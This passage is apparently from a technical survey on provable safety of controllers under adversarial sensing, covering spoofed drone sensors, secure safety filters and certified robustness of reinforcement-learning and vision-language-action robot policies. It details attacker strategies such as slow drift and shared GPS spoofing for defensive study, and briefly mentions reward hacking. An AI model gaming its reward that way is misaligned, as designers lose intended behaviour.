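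Critics consider the world model the weakest part of the approach. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, from the same year, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to turn a proof into a strong guarantee about what will happen there. Researchers who work on camera-guided vehicles concede much of this. Hsieh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that proving anything mathematically about the function from states to images makes no sense, because nobody knows all the conditions it depends on. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their image generator matches the camera it replaces. One of them, Clark Barrett, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal.

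Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. The error limits in RoVer-CoRe, for example, require knowing only how wrong the estimate can be, not how images arise. Supporters add that engineers must write down their assumptions to prove something, which lets others test them. When the correction by Miao and colleagues failed in 12 scenarios, for instance, they could trace every failure to the conformance assumption. A system can also check for observations that contradict its world model and hand over to a simpler controller when it finds one.

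These replies are fairly convincing for fog and low sun, because engineers can collect images in those conditions and widen the error limits to fit them. The replies are weaker against an attacker, who looks for images that nobody collected, and a monitor that relies on the same camera may not detect the contradiction. An error limit is then an assumption about what attackers can do. Engineers can test it against every attack they know of, but they can't prove it, and a discovery like the one about stereo cameras can disprove it after the vehicle is in service.

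## A drone whose position sensors are spoofed

A spoofer that imitates navigation satellites can make a drone's receiver report almost any position, so a guarantee that relies on a limit to the error in metres doesn't work against it. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US RQ-170 drone that Iran captured in 2011, a suspected case of GPS manipulation, and adds that sound waves can falsify a drone's motion sensors. The guarantee here relies instead on a limit to the number of false sensors. The attacker controls up to $q$ of the drone's $p$ sensors (a sparse attack) and chooses everything they report. The defender knows $q$, but not which sensors are false.

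Many detectors look for a sudden jump away from the drone's predicted motion. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), a slow drift can escape them for a long time. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) warns that false signals that adapt to the drone's movement can pass simple checks. The theory below covers both kinds of attack because it assumes nothing about the values the spoofed sensors report.

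### Recovering the state when some sensors lie

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when the readings still determine the true state. Their model is linear:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

The state $x$ holds the positions and velocities, and the matrix $A$ moves it forward by one time step. Each row of $C$ describes one sensor. The attack $e_t$ can take any value for spoofed sensors and is zero for the rest, and the set of spoofed sensors does not change. The drone's commands add a known term, which the defender can subtract.

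A state $z$ "shows up" on a sensor if a system that starts at $z$, with no attack, gives a nonzero reading on that sensor at some step. The theorem says that $N$ steps of readings determine the starting state, whatever $q$ false sensors report, exactly when every nonzero state shows up on more than $2q$ sensors:

$$\big|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{N-1}z)\big| > 2q \quad\text{for every } z\neq 0$$

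Here $\operatorname{supp}$ is the set of sensors with a nonzero reading. In a linear system, the difference between two states' readings is the reading of their difference, so the condition means that for any two different states, more than $2q$ sensors give different readings.

To see why the condition is necessary, take a nonzero state $z$ that shows up on $2q$ sensors or fewer.

1. Split those sensors into two groups, L and R, with at most $q$ sensors each.
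2. Let the sensors in L report what $z$ would produce, and let all other sensors report zero.
3. These readings fit a true state of zero with an attacker who controls L. They fit a true state of $z$ equally well, with an attacker who controls R and sets its readings to zero.
4. Both explanations need at most $q$ false sensors, so no algorithm can tell which is right.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds and two different states each fit the same readings with at most $q$ false sensors.

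1. The two explanations together involve at most $2q$ false sensors.
2. Every other sensor is honest in both explanations, so both states produce the same readings on it.
3. The difference between the states therefore gives zero on that sensor at every step.
4. So this difference, which is a nonzero state, shows up on at most $2q$ sensors. That contradicts the condition, and only one state can fit.

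For example, suppose three sensors measure a hovering drone's position along a line. Every nonzero position shows up on all three, and tolerating one false sensor requires more than two, so the drone can still work out its position if one sensor is false. If the readings are 10, 10 and 14 metres, the drone is at 10. With only two sensors, readings of 10 and 14 metres would reveal an attack, but the drone could be at either position.

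The theorem has a counterpart in error-correcting codes, where detecting errors takes less redundancy than correcting them. Engineers call a system $k$-sparse observable if the remaining readings still determine the state after any $k$ sensors are removed. Detecting an attack on $q$ sensors requires $q$-sparse observability, and recovering the state during one requires $2q$-sparse observability.

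It follows that the attacker must control fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this is the only limit for almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, but engineered systems can be exceptions. One of their examples is a power network with 35 sensors, where this limit alone would allow 17 false ones. Only one sensor measures an angle directly. The others measure power flows, which don't change if all the angles shift together, so an attacker who controls just the angle sensor can hide such a shift.

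A drone's velocity can be worked out from successive position readings, but its position can't be worked out from velocity readings alone, so ten extra velocity sensors would do nothing to protect the position. Taking more readings over time helps only up to a point. Once each sensor has supplied as many readings as the drone has state variables, further readings can't raise the number of false sensors the system tolerates. A drone with two position and two velocity variables reaches that limit after four readings from each sensor.

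### Finding the honest sensors

The most direct decoder tries every group of $p-q$ sensors. For each group, it assumes that no sensor is spoofed, computes the state that best fits the readings, and checks whether all the readings match that state. If they do, the state is the true one, because at most $q$ sensors in the group are spoofed, and by the theorem's condition the remaining sensors, at least $p-2q$ of them, determine the state on their own.

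With three sensors there are only three pairs to try. With 8 sensors of which 3 are false there are 56 groups, and with 60 sensors of which 20 are false there are about 4 × 10¹⁵. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every system. Even checking whether a system meets the theorem's condition is hard in general. But many systems split into modes, which are patterns of motion that evolve independently. If at least $2q+1$ sensors can observe each mode, a majority vote among them can recover each mode separately, in polynomial time.

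A solver can also search for the false sensors without trying every group. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) combines a logic solver with a numerical check. The logic solver proposes a set of false sensors, and the check tests whether the remaining sensors' readings are consistent with a single state. If they aren't, the check returns a small set of sensors whose readings are inconsistent with each other. At least one of those sensors must be false, and the logic solver applies this constraint to all later proposals. Returning these small sets, instead of only rejecting each failed proposal, cut the number of proposals by a factor of about 50, and a further shortcut raised the factor to 75. Without noise, the method always finds the true state if the theorem's condition holds.

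Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster decoder that solves a convex optimisation problem. It finds the state with the smallest total disagreement with the sensors, whereas the exact decoder finds the state that contradicts the fewest sensors. For readings of 10, 10 and 14, the total disagreement is smallest at the median, 10, which is the correct value.

But the convex decoder needs a stricter condition. For every nonzero state, the readings on any $q$ sensors must add up to less than the readings on all the others. Suppose the third sensor reports three times the position. The drone is at 10 metres, and the attacker changes the third reading from 30 to 42. The total disagreement is 12 at the true position but 8 at 14 metres, so the decoder returns 14. Trying pairs of sensors would still have found 10.

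In simulations of the power network where the angle sensor was never attacked, the convex decoder recovered the state in every run with up to 4 false sensors and in more than 90% of runs with up to 12. Fawzi and colleagues chose the false sensors at random, so the decoder may do worse against an attacker who picks the most useful ones. Shoukry and colleagues found several cases where the convex decoder returned a wrong state.

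### What noise does to the result

Even sensors that are not under attack never agree exactly. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) uses the three-sensor example to show that a difference between readings therefore does not prove an attack. If each unattacked sensor may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the defender can only check which readings are close enough to fit one position.

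The attacker can use this tolerance, but the estimate will be wrong by at most 1 metre. Any position that fits two of the three readings lies within 0.5 metres of at least one honest reading, which is itself within 0.5 metres of the truth. Shoukry and colleagues prove a general version for bounded noise, in which the error is at most a constant times the noise. The constant can be very large if the system barely meets the theorem's condition.

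Mishra and colleagues study Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. They run a separate Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, on each group of $p-q$ sensors, and look for a group whose errors match the expected noise over a long period. No method can guarantee a lower average error, because an attacker could force the same error even if the defender knew which sensors were false. But the guarantee covers only the average over a long enough period, so the estimate may still be far off when the drone reaches a fence.

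### Staying safe without knowing the position

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that any controller that brings a system to rest fast enough, despite $q$ false sensors, must have enough information to recover the system's state, so the sensors must meet the $2q$ condition. Safety can require less, because a drone that may be at either of two positions can still stay inside a fence if its next move is safe from both.

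The tool for this is a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ that is positive or zero exactly in the safe states. At every step, the controller must choose an action that satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The drone may use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining margin $h$ per step. If $h$ is not negative now, it will therefore not be negative at any later step. Suppose the fence is at 6 metres, so $h = 6-x$, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and steps of 0.05 seconds. At 4 metres, the drone may move at most 0.2 metres closer to the fence in one step, which is a speed of 4 m/s. At 5.5 metres, it may approach at only 1 m/s.

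A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state has an action that satisfies the condition. The distance to the fence may fail this test for a real drone, since a fast drone close to the fence can't stop in time. The function then has to account for speed as well. The safety filter picks the action closest to the ordinary controller's proposal among those that satisfy the condition.

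If the error in the position estimate is limited, a measurement-robust version requires the condition to hold for every state within that error of the estimate. If the estimate is 4 metres and the error could be as large as 0.5, the drone must act as if it were at 4.5 metres, so it may approach the fence at up to 3 m/s instead of 4. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that such versions can't handle an attacker whose false readings exceed the error limit.

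*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single estimate with the set of plausible states. A state is plausible if it fits the recent readings of at least $p-q$ sensors. Under $2q$-sparse observability, the set contains only the true state. Under $q$-sparse observability, it contains finitely many states, and with less redundancy it may contain infinitely many.

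In the simulated example, a vehicle moves in two dimensions and has two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and two velocity components. An attacker controls three of these eight sensors and makes their readings consistent with a false trajectory. The sensor readings leave two possible states in the $x$ direction and two possible positions in the $y$ direction, which combine into four plausible states. The filter kept the real vehicle inside the allowed region by keeping all four states inside it, without identifying the true one.

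The 2024 paper also gives a condition that guarantees, before deployment, that a safe action will exist under every possible attack. If an attacker can make two states look the same to the sensors, the difference between those states must not affect the safety limit. For the same vehicle with one false sensor, a speed limit meets this condition but a fence does not, because an attacker who controls one of two position sensors can shift the apparent position by any distance. Whether a safe action exists for the fence therefore depends on what the sensors report during the journey.

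### A geofence with two conflicting sensors

A one-dimensional example shows how the filter deals with a conflict. Let the fence run from −6 to 6 metres, with $\gamma$ and the step length as before, and assume that the drone obeys velocity commands at once. For each plausible position $x$, the velocity $u$ must satisfy

$$-2(6+x) \le u \le 2(6-x).$$

One sensor reports 2 metres and the other 5. A drone at 2 metres may fly at any velocity from −16 to 8 m/s, and a drone at 5 metres from −22 to 2 m/s. The ordinary controller commands 3 m/s to the right, which exceeds the limit at 5 metres, so the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, which is safe at both positions. As the drone moves right, both readings increase and the limit falls further.

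This caution reduces the space the drone can fly in. If it is really at 2 metres, it can never fly further right than 3 metres, because at that point the false reading would be at the fence.

If the sensors report −5 and 8 metres, there is no safe action. A drone at 8 metres must fly back left at 4 m/s or more, while a drone at −5 metres may fly left at no more than 2 m/s. In this example, a safe action exists exactly when the two readings differ by no more than 12 metres, the width of the fence.

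With noise, each plausible state grows into a small region around a central estimate. For a group $\Gamma$ of $p-q$ sensors, Tan and colleagues bound its radius by

$$r_\Gamma = \|A\|^{l}\;\frac{d_{\max}+d_\Gamma}{m_\Gamma}.$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the limit on the noise, and $d_\Gamma$ is the least noise that would make the group's readings fit one state. If $d_\Gamma$ exceeds $d_{\max}$, the filter discards the group. The number $m_\Gamma$ measures how strongly a change of state affects the group's readings, so groups that barely distinguish between states have large regions. The factor $\|A\|^l$ appears because the filter estimates the state $l$ steps ago and then projects it forward. For the drone in the experiments below, the factor is at most 1.16 after 3 steps but can reach 2.65 after 20.

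The complete filter then solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(Ax_\Gamma+Bu)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_\Gamma)+\Delta_\Gamma$$

for every group the filter has not discarded. The matrix $B$ describes the effect of the command $u$, $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command from the ordinary controller, $x_\Gamma$ is the centre of the group's region, and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is an extra margin proportional to the region's radius. Each side of the fence contributes one linear inequality per group, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

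The number of groups can still become a problem when there are many sensors. The efficient method that Tan and colleagues published in 2025 avoids most of this work by computing a cautious bound on the barrier condition directly from past readings and commands. This is faster, but it may restrict the drone more than necessary.

### Simulation and flight tests

Tan and colleagues tested the secure safety filter on a quadrotor, first in simulation and then in flight. *Secure Safety Filter* uses a simple model of horizontal flight, in which the drone's velocity approaches the commanded velocity with a fixed delay constant. The model advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. The filter receives eight readings, two for each position and velocity coordinate. It allows for one false reading, so it has to check eight groups of seven readings.

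In the simulation, the drone flew around a square with corners 5.7 metres from the centre lines, inside a fence at 6 metres. In the flight test, the corners were at 2.8 metres and the fence at 3 metres. Each test began with an ordinary safety filter. The team then falsified one reading of the $x$ position, and later switched on the secure filter. The table shows what happened before they switched on the secure filter.

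| False reading | Simulation | Left the fence? | Flight | Left the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 m | Yes | 2.5 m | Yes |
| True value plus random noise (standard deviation) | 0.5 m | No | 0.75 m | No |
| True value times a factor | 0.2 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| True value plus a shift | 0.5 m | No | 1.5 m | Yes |

After the team switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the permitted area if it had left, and stayed inside. Under the constant and scaled readings, it resumed its normal route. The filter can discard those readings because they don't match the drone's motion. A shifted reading moves exactly as the true one does, so the filter can't rule out either position. In the flight test with the 1.5-metre shift, the drone kept further from the right-hand fence, much as in the one-dimensional example.

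*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) notes that several studies of drone defences did not test them on physical drones in real time, so these flights are useful evidence. The attack was mild, though. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but for these flights the second set of readings was a software copy of the first. The two sets therefore matched exactly until the team changed one, and the filter never had to reconcile readings from two independent receivers. The team did not spoof a satellite signal but inserted the false values in software, after the drone had combined its raw sensor data. The secure filter also started only after the attack had begun, so the flights tested recovery more than prevention.

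### Assumptions an attacker can exploit

Fawzi and colleagues defend the assumption that the set of false sensors is fixed by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. This is plausible for malware, but a radio spoofer might switch targets in a moment. The secure filter uses only recent readings, so the set needs to stay fixed only while those readings are taken. With four readings per sensor, that takes 0.15 seconds. If the attacker falsifies one sensor's reading at the start of that period and another's at the end, every group of seven sensors contains a false reading, and the filter may discard the true state.

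Another weakness is that the filter remembers only recent readings. If a sensor jumps by 15 metres, the filter discards it, but accepts it again once the jump is no longer among those readings. The filter may never detect a slow drift. The receivers in the flight test are accurate to about 2 centimetres, so a drift of 4 centimetres per 0.15 seconds could be mistaken for noise. At that rate, two sensors that agree at first would be 12 metres apart after 45 seconds, and no safe action would be left in the one-dimensional example. A longer memory would reveal the drift, but it requires a model that stays accurate for longer.

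The theorem in *Secure Safety Filter* guarantees the drone's safety only if a safe action exists at every step, and Tan and colleagues write that this condition is hard to verify in general. When no safe action exists, their drone falls back to zero velocity. An attacker who can make the sensor readings diverge can therefore stop the drone at will. Stopping keeps the drone inside the fence only if it holds still, which is harder in wind or when its velocity readings are false.

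The theorem allows for noise in the readings but assumes that the drone moves exactly as the linear model predicts, so a gust of wind could make unspoofed readings appear inconsistent. The model also relies on the drone's inner control loop to follow velocity commands, and that loop uses motion sensors that sound waves can disturb.

Later in 2025, the same group addressed part of this problem in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025). They extend the filter to nonlinear systems with a limited disturbance and add a margin that keeps the system safe between samples. For an exact model with $2q$-sparse observability, they prove that a safe action always exists. With less redundancy, they still have to assume this. In simulation, a wheeled vehicle with two of its five sensors spoofed left its permitted strip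 without the filter but stayed inside with it. The sensors cannot determine the vehicle's state if it is stationary or always moves parallel to one of the axes.

The definition of one sensor matters at least as much as the model. In the flight test, the filter allowed for one false reading out of eight, but a spoofer that captures a GPS receiver could falsify four readings: its position and velocity in both directions. If the filter had to allow for any four false readings, all the position readings could be false and the drone could be anywhere. Treating each navigation unit as one sensor with four outputs would be better, and the definitions of Mao and colleagues permit this. If one of two units is false, two positions remain plausible. If one of three is false, the drone can recover its true position.

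Even this assumes that the attacker can't spoof several sensors at once. Receivers a few centimetres apart on the same drone pick up the same false satellite signal and may all report the same wrong position. With two spoofed receivers, the filter would find no disagreement. If the drone carried three spoofed receivers and one camera that determined its position from the ground below, a majority vote would discard the camera's reading, even though it was the only correct one.

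In the theorem, all receivers of the same satellite signals should count as one sensor. To tolerate one false source, a drone needs three sources, perhaps satellite navigation, a camera with a map of the ground, and radio beacons, and no single attack should be able to corrupt more than one of them. If the camera is accurate only to a metre or two, the filter must allow for that error and keep the drone further from the fence.

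## Reinforcement-learned policies with perturbed observations

The drone's safety filter enforced a fence that engineers could write as a formula, but many learned controllers are trained using only a reward. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. The result is a policy, which maps each observation to an action.

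An attacker who falsifies a policy's observations changes its actions, but those actions still take effect in the true state of the environment. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked a deep Q-network playing the video game Pong. This kind of policy estimates the total future reward of each action (its Q-value) and picks the action with the highest estimate. The network won every point without an attack, for the maximum score of 21, but lost every point, for the minimum score of −21, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

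Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong move in Pong matters much more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is flying away. An attacker can save its perturbations for those moments, so a policy that is robust at nearly every step can still lose.

### The worst attacker for a given policy

The usual model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward $R$, the probabilities $p$ of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues add a set $B(s)$ for each true state $s$, containing the observations an attacker may show the policy there. They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Under the worst attacker, a policy $\pi$ has the value

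$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

As in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the false observation $\hat s$ appears only inside the controller. For a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the rewards negated, so an attacker can also learn by trial and error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the policy and training such an attacker.

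Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example from the 2020 paper shows. Three states form a circle, and at each step the policy stays in its current state or moves to the next one. It earns one point for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so earning a point at every step adds up to a value of 100. The table gives each policy's value under the worst attack.

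| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is optimal without an attacker but earns no reward with one, because the attacker always shows it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that flips a coin ignores the observation, so the attacker cannot influence it. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flipping policy from all three states, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy.

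There may also be no policy that is best from every state. To keep the 100 points from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay there. If it ever moves in state 1, the attacker can make state 2 look like state 1 and lower the policy's score. A designer must therefore decide which starting states matter most. The proof covers only policies that use just the current observation, and Zhang and colleagues leave policies with memory to later work.

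They also prove that an attack costs little if the policy behaves almost the same for every observation in $B(s)$. The loss is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

times the largest difference in action probabilities (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is informative only if the action probabilities differ by less than about 0.5%, so it is more useful as a guide to training than as a certificate. Zhang and colleagues used it that way, adding a penalty for actions that change within $B(s)$.

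Simpler adversarial training, which attacks the policy while it learns, often made the policy worse. An ordinary policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. A policy trained with attacks on half of its steps scored 174 without an attack. A policy trained with the penalty scored 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under attack. As in the earlier cart-and-pole tests, scores depended on the choice of attack. An ordinary policy for a walking robot scored at least 4,469 under three of the attacks and 914 under a fourth.

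### Certifying that the action cannot change

A per-state certificate is a proof that no allowed attack changes the action in a given state. For a deep Q-network, let $a^*$ be the action it picks without an attack. For every other action $a$, a network verifier computes an upper bound on

$$Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\quad\text{over all }\hat s\in B(s),$$

by pushing ranges or linear bounds through the network, as for ACAS Xu. If no bound is above zero, $a^*$ stays on top whatever the attacker shows. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

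If every step of a run has such a certificate, the attacked run is identical to the unattacked one and earns the same reward. Zhang and colleagues certified every step in two of their four Atari games, again limiting the attacker to a change of 1/255 per pixel.

| Game | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, attacked | Robust policy, attacked | Certified actions of robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
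| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In the fourth game, Road Runner, the robust policy scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, but the verifier could certify only 47.5% of its actions. A policy can resist attacks and still be hard to certify. Another Pong policy, trained with simulated attacks instead of provable bounds, also kept its 21 points under attack, but the verifier could certify none of its actions.

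The guarantee on the total reward is lost if even a few steps lack certificates. In a 1,000-step run, a rate of 98.4% leaves 16 steps where the attacker might change the action. If two actions are possible at each of these steps, a verifier must follow up to $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs, and each departure from the original run leads to new states that need their own certificates. At the rate in Road Runner, the number of runs would have more than 150 digits. Even in Pong, the guarantee covers only the starting conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

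When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, almost any change in the observation changes the action slightly. A verifier can then bound only the size of the change in the action. Calculating how that change affects the reward requires a model of the machine, and closed-loop reachability analysis can do this only for small systems.

### Certifying the total reward with random noise

Policy smoothing, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, bounds the outcome of the whole run and lets individual actions change. At every step, the controller adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the observation, then acts on the noisy version. The attacker adds a perturbation $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$ and has a budget $B$ for the entire run:

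$$\sqrt{\|\varepsilon_1\|^2+\|\varepsilon_2\|^2+\dots}\ \le B$$

The attacker may spend it all at once or spread it out, and may base each perturbation on everything that has happened so far. If the policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ under the noise alone, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

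A task with one step and one reading shows where the formula comes from. Let the true reading be 0 and $\sigma=1$, and suppose that the policy succeeds whenever the noisy reading is below 2.33, which happens 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 1 raises the reading by 1, so the policy now succeeds only if the noise is below 1.33, which happens 90.8% of the time. By the theorem, a longer or more complicated task cannot have a lower success rate under attack for the same $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$. The bound therefore cannot be improved without assuming something about the task or the policy.

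| Success with noise, no attack | Guaranteed at $B=\sigma$ | At $B=2\sigma$ | At $B=3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 86.2% | 53.6% |
| 99% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |

Researchers already had this bound for image classifiers, but it didn't carry over directly. The policy's actions can reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can adjust the next perturbation accordingly. Kumar and colleagues show that this doesn't help in the worst case:

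1. An attacker who acts at random can do at least as well by always making the most damaging of the random choices, so only deterministic attackers matter.
2. The noise is equally strong in every direction. Once the earlier steps have happened, the worst-case success rate depends only on the length of the remaining perturbation, not on its direction or on how the attacker divides it between one step and the next.
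3. The proof can therefore shift the budget from a later step to the one before it without changing the worst case. Repeating this moves the whole budget into a single reading at the first step, which is the one-step task above.

"Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome of a run. Applying the theorem to the events "at least one point", "at least two points" and so on, then adding up the probability bounds, gives a bound on the average total reward.

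In practice, $p$ is estimated from test runs, and these experiments used 10,000 per policy. Even if all 10,000 succeed, $p$ is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence, and the formula then guarantees a success rate of only 67% at $B=3\sigma$. More runs would raise this guarantee, but no finite number could raise it to 100%.

### Certified and measured scores

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothing on balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and playing Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. On the pole and Pong tasks, the smoothed policies' certified average score against every attacker was higher than the score an undefended policy achieved under one practical attack. The smoothed policies scored much higher under attack than their certified averages. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certified averages were lower than necessary or their attack was too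 weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, in which the first player to reach 21 points wins. The theorem allows for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each point is almost a fresh start. Long tasks are also a problem, because a small persistent sensor error eventually exceeds any budget. For example, an attacker who adds an error of size 0.05 at every step uses up a budget of 1 after 400 steps. The certificate of Wang, Weng and Daniel covers small persistent errors indefinitely.

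*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended reward bounds to other ways of measuring the attack, and to attacks on the actions themselves. The larger gains since then have come from changes in training. The 2021 policies were simply trained with noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) also penalises a policy during training when its two highest Q-values are close together, because a small perturbation can then reverse their order. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the Q-values realistic.

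The method at most doubled the certified score, on the pole-balancing task with $\sigma=0.4$ and total budgets between 0.2 and 1. In a simulated motorway task, where the policy observes the motion of nearby cars, it raised the certified score at every noise level. Under actual attacks on the motorway task, policies trained only with noise lost much of their score at budgets of 0.4 and above, while policies trained with both noise and the new method kept theirs. Gains in the Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most tasks. For example, the motorway task took 13.8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 7. The method works only for policies that choose from a list of actions.

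In these tests too, measured scores were higher than the certified ones, partly because the attacks started using their budget at the first step instead of waiting for the moments that mattered. The smallest gap between the top two Q-values in 10,000 pole-balancing games was still at most 0.0002, so a per-state certificate would probably fail somewhere in those games even for the improved policies.

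The certified budgets for images are very small. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues report their clearest gains in Pong for total budgets up to 0.25. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 image by 1/255 has a size of 0.33, and Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker to make that change in every frame. A sticker that turns fifty pixels from white to black has a size of about 7.

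### Robot policies built on vision-language models

The newest robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but an attacker can mislead them in the same way. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), a standard smoothing certificate requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for networks of this size. Policy smoothing needs only one noisy observation per step in operation, but 10,000 one-minute test runs on a real robot would take a week. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (March 2026) still described certificates as best suited to single perception components and certification of the whole model as an open challenge.

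*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) presents a certificate for complete robot policies that uses no noise. The attacker may put anything into one region of the image, such as a printed patch, as long as the region fits inside a square of known size. The region may move between steps. The defender has a fixed set of masks, chosen so that every possible region is completely covered by at least one of them.

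At each decision, the defender covers the image with one mask and computes an action. The defender then adds each mask in the set, one at a time, as a second mask and computes the action again. If all the results are close to the first one, the robot carries out the first action. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, whatever it looked like, so the image under that pair of masks is the same as it would be without an attack. The robot's action is therefore provably close to one that the attacker couldn't influence. If every decision in a run passes this test, the whole run has a certificate.

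The test needs a numerical definition of "close", because two good actions are rarely identical. Lu and colleagues measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the action, then set a common tolerance so that at most a chosen share of unattacked runs fails the test. A wider tolerance rejects fewer of these runs but weakens the guarantee.

The certificate applies only to a run that has passed, so no one can guarantee in advance that a run will pass. When no mask passes, the robot falls back on an uncertified action, and an attacker may be able to cause this. As the robot approaches a patch, the patch can also become larger in the image than the permitted square. With $K$ masks, a decision may take up to $K^2+K+1$ passes through a large network, or 91 for nine masks, which makes it harder to react in time. A movement close to one the patch did not influence can still drop the cup, so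 Lu and colleagues' proof that the task succeeds also assumes that actions this close to the masked predictions complete it. They tested the defence against patches in simulation and on a real robot, and against altered object textures only in simulation.

### What the noise costs, and why a reward is not a rule

Smoothing needs more noise to protect against larger attacks, and more noise makes a policy perform worse. Suppose that doubling $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowers the success rate without an attack from 99% to 90%. For an attack budget of 1, the guaranteed success rate then falls from 90.8% to 78%. The two policies have about the same guarantee at a budget of 2, and at 3 the noisier policy has the better one, 41% instead of 25%. The extra noise is therefore a bad choice if the engineer expects weak attacks. Wang and colleagues note that the certified score of a smoothed policy is far below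 the same policy's score without noise, and that it drops quickly to zero as the budget grows.

A bound on average reward is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. A car certified to average 95 points out of 100 might always arrive slightly late, or it might crash on every twentieth trip. The reward may also be wrong, so that a policy can earn its certified score in a way its designers didn't intend. Manganaris and colleagues list this problem, known as reward hacking, among the reasons to prefer formal specifications.

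Smoothing can address a rule directly if "success" means obeying it for the whole run. Suppose a policy breaks the safe-distance rule in one run out of a million under noise alone. An attacker with a budget of $\sigma$ could raise that to as much as 87 in a million, and one with $2\sigma$ to about 1 in 340. Confirming the original rate would take roughly three million test runs without a violation, and smoothing can never guarantee a rate of zero. A full set of per-state certificates does preserve a rule exactly, but so far only in games as simple as Pong and from known starting conditions. For a rule that a car must never break, it is more practical to add a shield that blocks the policy's forbidden actions.

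## Bounding the response time of a self-driving software stack

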